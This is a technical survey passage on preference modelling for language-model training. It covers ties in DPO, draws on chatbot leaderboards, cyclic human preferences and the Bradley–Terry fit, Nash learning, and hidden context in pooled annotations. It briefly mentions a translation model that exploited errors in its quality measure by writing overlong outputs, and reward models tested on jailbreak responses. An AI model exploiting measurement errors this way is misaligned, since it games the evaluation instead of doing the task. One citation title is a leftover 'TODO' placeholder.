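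Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores an answer by how much more likely the language model is to write it than before training. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these scores into probabilities of the annotators' choices, and DPO adjusts the model to make those probabilities as high as possible.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with the Rao–Kupper model in one version and the Davidson model in another. They assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which means setting θ to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model. They then compared both versions with standard DPO on translation and summarisation.

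The researchers used automatic scores to identify ties rather than asking people to label them. For translation, a model with 7 billion parameters translated each sentence repeatedly, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on all the human comparisons, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as a tie. Standard DPO needs a winner in every pair, so for that method the researchers marked one answer in each tied pair as the winner.

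The table gives each method's best result and how far the model had moved from its starting point by then. This distance is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if training has changed nothing. The table leaves out one translation run that got a high BLEURT score by writing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | Distance | Summaries, win rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
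| Before training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Standard DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| Standard DPO, with ties | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

Adding ties made standard DPO slightly worse. The two tie models could use ties without much loss, and they often kept the language model closer to its starting point. This is useful because language models that move far from their starting point tend to score well because of errors in the quality measure, as happened with the overlong translations.

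The differences in win rate are small compared with the noise. Each win rate comes from 256 summaries, which a reward model compared with human-written ones, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The results were less favourable in a smaller French–English translation experiment, where both tie models beat standard DPO's best BLEURT score by only a tenth of a point and scored worse on two other quality measures. The Rao–Kupper version's translations were also about 20% too long.

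The 2025 version of the paper adds two harder tests. In one, Chen and colleagues treated two translations as tied if different quality measures ranked them differently. In the other, they took school maths problems that a model had solved correctly in all eight attempts and treated two of the solutions as tied. They report that the tie models beat standard DPO on both tasks. However, the training treats both kinds of tie the same way. Two correct solutions may well be equally good, but translations on which the measures disagree are closer to a case of indecision.

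*TODO*, by Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), also trains on three-way labels with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

### Does the tie model matter, or just gentler training?

Ties could help because the model learns which answers are equally good, or simply because they hold training back. To separate these explanations, we can look at what a tie does to the score gap d between two answers. If we count the tie as half a win for each answer, the Bradley–Terry loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

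log(e^(d/2) + e^(-d/2)).

In the Davidson model, apart from a constant, it is

log(e^(d/2) + e^(-d/2) + ν).

Both are smallest when d is zero, and so is the Rao–Kupper loss. So Christiano and colleagues' half-votes already push tied answers towards equal scores, and the tie models mainly change how strong that push is. With the settings above and a small gap, the push is 1.5 times as strong under Rao–Kupper as with half-votes, and half as strong under Davidson.

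In the experiments above, standard DPO was trained on a single winner for each tie instead of half-votes. For the summaries, these winners contained little information. When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair, the win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, which could easily be chance. So the experiments show that using a tie model is better than picking an almost arbitrary winner, but not that it is better than using half-votes.

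Before training, every DPO score is zero, so tied answers already have equal scores and a tie has no effect. Once the clear pairs have moved the model, ties pull some of the scores back together. A larger value of β, a DPO setting, also keeps the model closer to its starting point. If ties only limited how far the model moves, standard DPO with a larger β should do just as well at the same distance from that starting point.

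For summaries, the Rao–Kupper version had win rates of 62%, 66% and 68% at distances of roughly 4, 6 and 11, compared with 58%, 59% and 64% for standard DPO on clear pairs. Each difference alone could be chance, but together they suggest that the tie model did more than slow the training down. We can't make this comparison for Chinese–English translation, because none of the standard runs on clear pairs ended at a distance below 29. The score hadn't fallen at the largest β, so a larger β might have matched the tie models.

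Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that graded labels can also reduce the error from limited data. Their method counts a tie as 0.5 and "slightly better" as, say, 0.75. If a coin flip decided the winner of each tie instead, the average effect on training would be the same, but the flips would add randomness that the model has to average out. In their experiments, finer labels led to more accurate reward models, and adding some ties helped further.

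### Two results that look like better modelling

Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu, whose bias result was described earlier, also trained language models with the Rao–Kupper formula. They had no ties labelled by people, so they asked two language models which pairs of answers in a dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons were equally good. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Liu and colleagues then trained on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The tie-aware model beat standard DPO more often as the share of ties increased, and it won clearly when all the pairs were tied.

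We can learn little about modelling indifference from the last comparison. If all the pairs are tied, the tie-aware loss is already at its minimum before training, so training should leave the model unchanged. The tie-aware model's win therefore suggests that the model gives better answers before training than after training on people's choices between nearly equal answers. This is a reason to drop those choices or treat them as ties, but not to prefer one option over the other.

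The other result is about the bias in datasets without ties, which arises if people pick at random when they would have declared a tie. This bias shrinks the gap between close answers by a fraction t², where t is the share of ties people would declare between equally good answers. With θ = 5, t is two thirds, so small gaps shrink by 44%. When the researchers corrected for this during training, the accuracy of a very small model rose from 53% to 60%, and a larger model beat standard DPO in 54–56% of the comparisons that two language models decided.

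But removing this bias can't explain the gain in accuracy on its own. The bias changes the size of a gap and never its direction, so with unlimited data the model would rank the answers correctly even without a correction. The correction also seems to go the wrong way. Liu and colleagues describe subtracting the bias from the model's current gap before calculating the loss. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it enlarges the gap used in the loss, and training can stop at a smaller gap between the actual scores. If the true gap is 1 and θ is 5, ordinary training gives a gap of 0.58 and the corrected version gives 0.33. If the method works as described, its benefit probably comes from gentler training.

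### Ties between answers that differ in style

More recent work shows that ties can help even with the standard DPO loss. Suppose Nadia cares only about how thorough an answer is, but thorough answers tend to be long. A model trained on her choices may learn to give long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. To prevent this, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in features such as length to the training data, and picks each pair's winner at random.

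Random labels on tied answers penalise any gap between their scores. Suppose the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher. The loss is 0.13 if the longer answer is labelled as preferred and 2.13 if the shorter one is, for an average of 1.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. Training therefore shrinks the gap by reducing the weight on length and other irrelevant features, the only ways in which the answers differ. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes this as regularisation that acts only on the irrelevant features, whereas a larger β restrains everything the model learns.

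Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear version of DPO, that collecting more ordinary comparisons generally doesn't remove the weight on irrelevant features. However, if Nadia's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores that depended only on thoroughness, unlimited data would reduce the weight on length to zero. The problem arises because the model doesn't fit her choices perfectly, and putting some weight on length improves the fit.

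The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes the experiments. In one of them, a language model with about a billion parameters recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with quality. The researchers then tested the model on new hotels for which this correlation was the same, absent or reversed.

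| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

This is the best evidence so far that ties do more than make training gentler. The last two rows use the same number of ties and the same loss, but accuracy on the reversed test differs by 10 points. Gentler training can't easily explain this difference, because both sets of ties should have that effect. It might explain some of the 13-point gain from the less varied ties, although those ties still differed a little in the irrelevant details.

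The results also limit what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' finding that ties hurt standard DPO. Chen and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of text as in training, where Moya and colleagues also found no benefit from ties. Ties help when the irrelevant features stop predicting quality.

Some ties are more useful for training than others, because a tie that the model already scores as equal changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on clear pairs and then select the ties to which it gives the largest score gaps. In a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties selected this way led to 92% accuracy, compared with 75% for 500 random ones. In another task, the safer of two answers was always better but usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68% with selected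 ties and 59% with random ones. For their summaries, Chen and colleagues instead chose the pairs with the smallest gaps.

In these experiments, the researchers knew or controlled what made an answer better. With ties from real annotators, the reason for the tie would matter. If an annotator declares a tie because she missed a factual error in one answer, training on it pushes the model to treat the error as irrelevant. If she is undecided between a clear answer and a thorough one, training treats the two as exactly equal in value, a judgment she never made. In a discussion below the blog post, its writers acknowledge that the method can't do better than the best available judgment of which answers are equally good.

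### What does a draw on a leaderboard mean?

Users of public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena can declare a draw instead of voting for one of the two answers. Many rating systems come from chess and treat a draw as evidence that the two sides are equally good. In the Elo system, for example, a player rated 200 points above the opponent is expected to score about 0.76 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A draw therefore lowers the player's rating, by about 8 points if ratings can change by up to 32 points per game.

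Two chatbots may draw because the question was easy. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a much weaker one will both give the right answer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested whether draws contain useful information about ability, using four rating systems and three datasets of real votes. Predictions of later votes, including draws, were 1–3% more accurate in relative terms when draws were ignored in updating the ratings. The difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted draws better than the closeness of the ratings did.

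Easy questions distort the ratings. For example, chatbot A might beat chatbot B on 60% of hard questions, lose on 20% and draw on 20%, but always draw on easy ones.

| Share of easy questions | A's score, draws as half a win | A's score, draws ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 54% | 75% |

If we count draws as half a win, A's lead depends on what users ask. Ignoring draws avoids this, but it hides the fact that most users with easy questions wouldn't notice a difference. Which score is better depends on whether we want to know which chatbot is more capable or how much a typical user would gain by switching.

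Draws do contain some information about relative ability, at least on average. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that closely matched chatbots had more of them. This is compatible with the 2025 result, because a single draw may depend mostly on the question while the draw rate over hundreds of questions still reflects the gap between the chatbots. A rating system could use both kinds of information by estimating how likely each question is to produce a draw, much as the models with varying thresholds do for people and pairs.

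## Do human comparisons form cycles, and what does a single score then represent?

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't represent a cycle. Pooling several people's judgments can create cycles, but it is harder to tell whether one person's preferences can be cyclic, because people also change their judgments for other reasons.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles using five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning.

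| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs look almost alike, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The discs for a and e look clearly different, so he expected the same people to choose e over a. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

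Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a short first session and kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. Six students' majority choices contained cycles, all in the predicted direction, and five of the six cases were statistically significant in Tversky's tests. In an interview afterwards, one student described the rule accurately. When asked whether it could lead to cycles, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

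Tversky found a similar pattern when 15 students, again selected in a first session, chose between college applicants. Their majority choices were cyclic in 31% of the groups of three applicants, compared with the 20% expected from noise alone.

Because he chose both the options and the people, these experiments show that cycles can occur but not how common they are. He also doubted that the rule was irrational, since ignoring small differences saves effort and usually does little harm. But it can lead to mistakes. A car buyer who ignores small price differences may add one cheap extra after another to a $2,089 car, then find that he prefers the basic model to the resulting $2,593 car.

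### Conditions on choice frequencies

Tversky counted a person as preferring A to B if she picked A more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on frequencies. If p(A, B) is the probability of picking A over B, *weak stochastic transitivity* requires that

if p(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A, C) ≥ 1/2.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C). The Bradley–Terry model and all other models with a common link function satisfy this condition because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

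Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that someone can violate even the weak condition without ever having cyclic preferences. In their example, a professor meets a student three days a week and always picks whichever of two meeting places is closer to where she has just taught. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her ranking on each day is consistent.

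Changing rankings can't explain every pattern, though. Whenever the professor ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. This happens on at least a share p(A, B) + p(B, C) - 1 of all occasions, so

p(A, B) + p(B, C) - p(A, C) ≤ 1.

This *triangle condition* has to hold for any three options in any order. With up to five options, if every triple satisfies it, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those frequencies. Suppose another professor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce these frequencies, because any mixture that matches the first two would rank A over C at least 80% of the time.

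### How noise can mimic a cycle

Observed frequencies also vary by chance. Suppose Nadia is indifferent between all the options and picks either option in a pair half the time. If she answers each question an odd number of times, so no pair is tied, her majority choices contain a cycle 25% of the time with three options and 88% of the time with five.

Weak preferences cause almost as much trouble. Suppose Nadia ranks three options in the order A, B, C, but picks A over B only 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60%. After 21 answers about each pair, her majority choices still form a cycle about 17% of the time. This is one reason Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they are indifferent.

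A proper test uses all the pairs together to assess whether chance could have produced the violations. Iverson and Falmagne did this in 1985 for weak stochastic transitivity and found that only one of the violations in Tversky's data was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the triangle condition. Six of the eight students had observed frequencies that violated it, but only one student's violation was significant.

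The student who picked e over a 85% of the time shows how this is possible. Any single ranking must contradict at least one of the five preferences in the cycle, so even if the ranking changes between answers, the five frequencies can add up to at most 4. The student's frequencies add up to 4.10, and with only 20 answers per pair, chance can easily produce the extra 0.10.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for cyclic choices. They used three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Only one student violated the triangle condition significantly, in two of the three sets. Among 107 older datasets that pooled answers from many people, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

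### Changing rankings or real cycles?

A mixture of rankings could therefore explain most of these data, but it may not be the right explanation. To match the choice frequencies of Tversky's student, nearly all the rankings in the mixture would have to contradict only one preference in the cycle. One such ranking is d, e, a, b, c, which puts the two safest gambles first, the riskiest one third and the middle one last. No obvious attitude to risk would lead to this order, and Tversky's rule explains the same choices more simply.

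Frequencies also don't show which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the method of Regenwetter and colleagues assumes people draw at random from a mixture of preferences for each choice. If the professor answered all three questions on the same day, her answers would never form a cycle. Now suppose another person always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the other option by mistake a third of the time. This person's frequencies would also be two thirds, but the answers would form a cycle on about a third of days. An observer could therefore tell the two people apart by looking at each day's answers separately.

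*Risky decision making* (2016) also judged the earlier evidence for cycles inconclusive, because transitive models could explain it. Stronger evidence comes from Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, who designed lotteries around a paradox of probability. For example, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts:

- X pays €2, €4 or €9.
- Y pays €1, €6 or €8.
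- Z pays €3, €5 or €7.

All three pay €5 on average. But if we draw from each independently, X pays more than Y, Y pays more than Z, and Z pays more than X, each with probability 5/9. Someone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. With lotteries of this kind, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered transitive explanations with noise.

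Cycles seem possible for individuals, at least when someone designs the options to produce them, but there is much less evidence that they are common elsewhere. Even if cycles are rare, that doesn't prove that people have stable rankings. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several random ways of choosing between three options also produce transitive choices with fairly high probability.

### The exact test for a single score

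The Bradley–Terry model requires more than an absence of cycles. Let L(A, B) be the log odds of picking A over B. If L(A, B) = r(A) - r(B) for every pair, then

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same is true of longer cycles. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse for connected comparison graphs: if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle in the graph, Bradley–Terry scores fit the frequencies exactly. To find them, we give one option a score of 0 and add up the log odds along any path from each other option to it. The zero sums guarantee that every path gives the same score.

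The table compares this test with the earlier conditions.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle condition | Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 33% | no | no | yes | no |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | yes | no | no | no |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the third row, A is clearly best and C is clearly worst, so there is no cycle. The Bradley–Terry model still fails, because it requires the log odds around the loop to sum to zero, and here they sum to 0.41 + 0.41 - 2.20 = -1.39. A single score with a different link function could fit these frequencies.

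Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure quality, because a fixed bonus for answers in a familiar format would leave the sums at zero.

A dataset can't be used to detect cyclic preferences if its comparison graph has no cycles. This is the case when the graph is a path or a star, or when each prompt has only one pair of answers. Bradley–Terry scores can then match the observed frequencies perfectly, regardless of how people would have judged the missing pairs.

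### What the fit returns when the test fails

Software returns Bradley–Terry scores even if no scores fit the data exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. "Closest" means having the lowest average KL divergence across pairs, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. A pair's KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting choices with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

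When all the choices are nearly even, Xing shows that this is almost the same as choosing scores to minimise

the sum over all pairs of w(A, B) × (L(A, B) - (r(A) - r(B)))²,

where w(A, B) is the share of comparisons that involve A and B. This splits the log odds into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder that no scores can represent. Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye brought this split, a version of the *Hodge decomposition*, to the study of rankings in 2011. For the professor with three meeting places, the cyclic remainder is everything, so all three places get the same score.

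The fit can even reverse a preference that the majority choices get right. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. People notice B's advantage over C easily, perhaps because B is a copy of C with an obvious mistake corrected. A's larger advantage over C is harder to spot. With one choice of numbers, people pick

- A over B 60% of the time,
- A over C 60% of the time,
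- B over C 88% of the time.

Every majority favours the better answer. But if people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A.

If people compare every pair equally often, the scores put the items in order of total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 times, B wins 128 times and C wins 52 times. Although B loses to A, it comes first because it beats C so often.

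The order also depends on which pairs the developer chooses. If people compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score, even though nobody's preferences had changed. So when the test fails, a score partly measures how an answer did against the answers people compared it with.

### How large is the cyclic part in real votes?

Xing tested the Bradley–Terry model on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes about 64 chatbots. He excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. Its graph has 74 - 32 + 1 = 43 independent cycles around which the log odds could fail to sum to zero.

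The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size of the log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Some of this is noise. When Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times, the average share was 2.5%, and few simulations gave a share as large as the real one (p = 0.008).

The single score loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. The corrected loss is about the same as the loss from predicting a probability of 52% when the true probability is 50%.

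The result depends somewhat on how we treat ties. Counting them as half-wins instead of dropping them raises the p-value to 0.06 for the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant if pairs with few votes are included as well. In Xing's breakdown by type of prompt, the excess was largest for coding, where answers may be hardest to judge, and absent for mathematics, but each category had too few votes for a reliable comparison.

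Even if the excess is real, it may not come from cyclic preferences. The votes pool many people and prompts, which can create a cyclic part even if each person has consistent scores for each prompt. The test also assumes the Bradley–Terry link function, and a different link function might explain some of the misfit. The scores are for chatbots, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. A chatbot may do well on one kind of question and badly on another, so we can't use these votes to estimate how often people have cyclic preferences between answers to the same prompt.

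### Models without a single score

A *general preference model* predicts the probability that one answer beats another without requiring a score for each. The simplest version reads both answers together and can represent any pattern, but ranking K answers this way takes about K² comparisons. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe a cheaper version that gives each answer a list of numbers, or vector. With two numbers per answer, the log odds of A beating B are

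a₁b₂ - a₂b₁.

If we draw each answer's vector as an arrow from the centre of a circle, an answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it more than half the time. Three answers with arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around the circle, form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

But no fourth arrow can beat all three, because they don't fit within half a turn. More numbers per answer help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, there are some cycles to which the model can't add an answer that beats every other. They therefore add an ordinary score:

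log odds = difference in scores + cyclic part.

An answer with a high enough score can then beat every answer in a cycle.

All three kinds of model were trained on about 80,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two sizes for the models with vectors.

| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | Vectors only | Score and vectors |
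|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains are small, and picking the better of two sizes favours the newer models. The gains also aren't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. The benchmark's correct answers are fixed in advance, so a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every question right. The cyclic part may help simply by making the model more flexible. Huang and colleagues found that it probably also captured some of the ordinary ranking, because the vectors weren't centred on zero as their theory requires.

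### Choosing an answer without a score

Without scores, a developer needs another way to decide which answers a language model should give. *Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game between two language models. Each writes an answer, and a preference model gives the probability that one answer beats the other. The goal of training is a language model that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In practice, training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting version.

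If one answer beats every other more than half the time, the solution without the penalty is to always give that answer. In Xing's example this is A, so Nash learning avoids the reversal. In a cycle, the solution is a mixture. Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 90%. The language model should then give B two thirds of the time and A and C one sixth each, because no opponent can beat this mixture more than half the time.

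It isn't obvious that users want this. If people compare every pair equally often, C wins 65% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and A wins 35%, so Bradley–Terry scores put C first. Nash learning rarely gives C because an opponent could choose B, which beats C in most comparisons, but a person asking about a carpet stain has no such opponent. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the method more pessimistic than reward-based training because it guards against that opponent, and question whether it is always appropriate.

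A proposed alternative starts with one answer and repeatedly moves to another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The language model learns to give each answer as often as this process reaches it in the long run. If a single score fits the preferences exactly, this method gives the same result as Nash learning and reward-based training. Koriyama and Liang prove that if the part that doesn't fit is small, this method and Nash learning both stay close to reward-based training and differ from it in almost the same way. Most of that difference appears by the second round of training, so further rounds may add little.

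Huang and colleagues compared preference models built on Gemma 2B by using them to train a larger language model, Gemma 2 9B, with a method that approximates Nash learning. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which another AI system judges the answers, rose from 38.4% to 48.8% with a Bradley–Terry preference model. It reached 52.2% with their combined model and a schedule that emphasises the score first and the cyclic part later. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with a single score, and the rest may come partly from the schedule.

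### Is the extra complexity worth it?

The Bradley–Terry model is still the usual choice. The introduction *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) describes it as heavily used for learning rewards from preferences. The Chatbot Arena result gives this practice some support, since a single score captures nearly all the predictable variation in those votes.

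A fitted score can have a small average loss and still reverse the majority's preference between close options. In Xing's example, if the majorities were 51% for A over B, 51% for A over C and 56% for B over C, the loss would be only about 0.0013 bits, but the fit would still rank B above A. This matters little if A and B really are that close, but people may also split almost evenly because they overlook an important difference, such as a subtle safety problem. A general preference model wouldn't solve this, because it would learn the same nearly even split.

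A few prompts could also have large cycles without changing the average much. Koriyama and Liang's guarantee depends on the largest misfit between any two answers, not the average, so the Arena result doesn't show that the different training methods would agree. The case for dropping the single score is therefore strongest for prompts on which people's choices are strongly cyclic and far from evenly split. To find such prompts, developers would need repeated comparisons between at least three answers to the same prompt, which most preference datasets don't contain.

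## What does a reward model learn from comparisons pooled over many people?

Pooled answers can form a cycle even when every person is consistent. If three equal groups of annotators rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If people's rankings were random, the majority preferences of a large group would form a cycle about 9% of the time with three answers, and more often with more answers. Real annotators usually agree more than that, so cycles should be rarer. Pooling loses information even when there is no cycle.

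### What an even split can hide

Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B. Perhaps half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, in which case a developer might want to give different people different answers. Or perhaps everyone is indifferent, and either answer will do. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. They describe each question with three numbers:

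- μ is the average lean towards A, where a person's lean is her probability of picking A minus her probability of picking B.
- τ is the variance of this lean between people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that would have been "neither" if the annotators had been free to say so.

Forced choices reveal only μ. If μ is zero, any values of τ and α that add up to at most 1 fit the data equally well.

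We can find τ by asking some annotators the same question twice. τ/2 equals the probability that two different people disagree minus the probability that one person's two answers disagree. Suppose different people disagree 50% of the time, but individuals change their answers only 10% of the time. Then τ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1, so most of the split comes from lasting disagreement. This assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her lean. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, we will overestimate τ.

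A "neither" button reveals α, but it doesn't separate indifference from indecision.

Estimating τ and α precisely for a single question takes many answers. Suppose each is at least 0.2 away from its cutoff, and we want to know with 95% confidence whether it is above or below. Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case guarantee then requires about 3,800 repeated pairs of answers and 15,300 single ones. Estimating the average τ for a whole dataset would take far fewer answers, because we could combine disagreement rates from many questions.

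### Counting wins instead of averaging utilities

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that a standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins against the others. This is the ranking by total wins described earlier. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each option any score.

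At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model predicts that an option with a higher score will do better against every opponent, so that option must have won more often. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists and doesn't change the options' order.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the rest. Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it. For 55% of users, A is better by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 45%, B is better by 10. If everyone always picks the answer she prefers, A wins 55% of the time and gets a score 0.20 higher. But B is better on average, by

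0.45 × 10 - 0.55 × 1 = 3.95.

If the 45% preferred B by only 1 unit, A would be better on average by 0.10, and the choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that learns from such comparisons, there is a population for which it ranks the options differently from average utility.

As in Xing's example, the ranking also depends on which other answers people compare. Suppose we add answer C, a badly written version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, but the students who need the grant still prefer C to A. A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% and C wins 22.5%, so B now has the highest score. The fitted scores imply that people pick B over A about 63% of the time, but they do so only 45% of the time. Adding C improves the ranking if the 45% care a lot about the grant, and makes it worse if they care only a little.

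This also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 45% of its comparisons and A would come first. A related problem, that near-copies of an answer distort the ranking, has a partial remedy. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can make it robust to them.

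Another way to calculate an option's Borda count is to average its percentile in each person's ranking. A person who cares a great deal therefore has no more influence than one who barely cares. That may be a good thing, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility also requires a common scale on which to compare one person's gains with another's losses, and choices alone don't provide one.

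The two standards agree if hidden context acts like ordinary noise that is independent between options and has the same distribution for each. They can also agree if people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If each student's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the 55% would pick A about 73% of the time and the rest would almost never pick it, so B would win 60% of the comparisons. But a preference of 100 units would have hardly any more effect than one of 10. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) finds that the standard approach can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones, and proposes an alternative. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) also models each user with her own Bradley–Terry scores. It defines a training method's *distortion* as how far the method can fall short of the best average utility in the worst case.

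### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by training a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version estimates an average and a spread, like the models described earlier. The other estimates a probability for each of several fixed scores. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that something missing from the model's input may be affecting people's choices.

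The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models received no label showing which standard applied. The researchers then gave each model pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher. The "cautious" models in the table rate each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution.

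| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

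Without the caution, both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the single-score model did. The improvement therefore comes from avoiding answers with uncertain scores, which requires a distribution over scores. A developer who knew which standard each annotator had used could train two models, but often nobody records this.

The distributions reflected the mixture of standards. In the version with an average and a spread, differences between the answers' average scores explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

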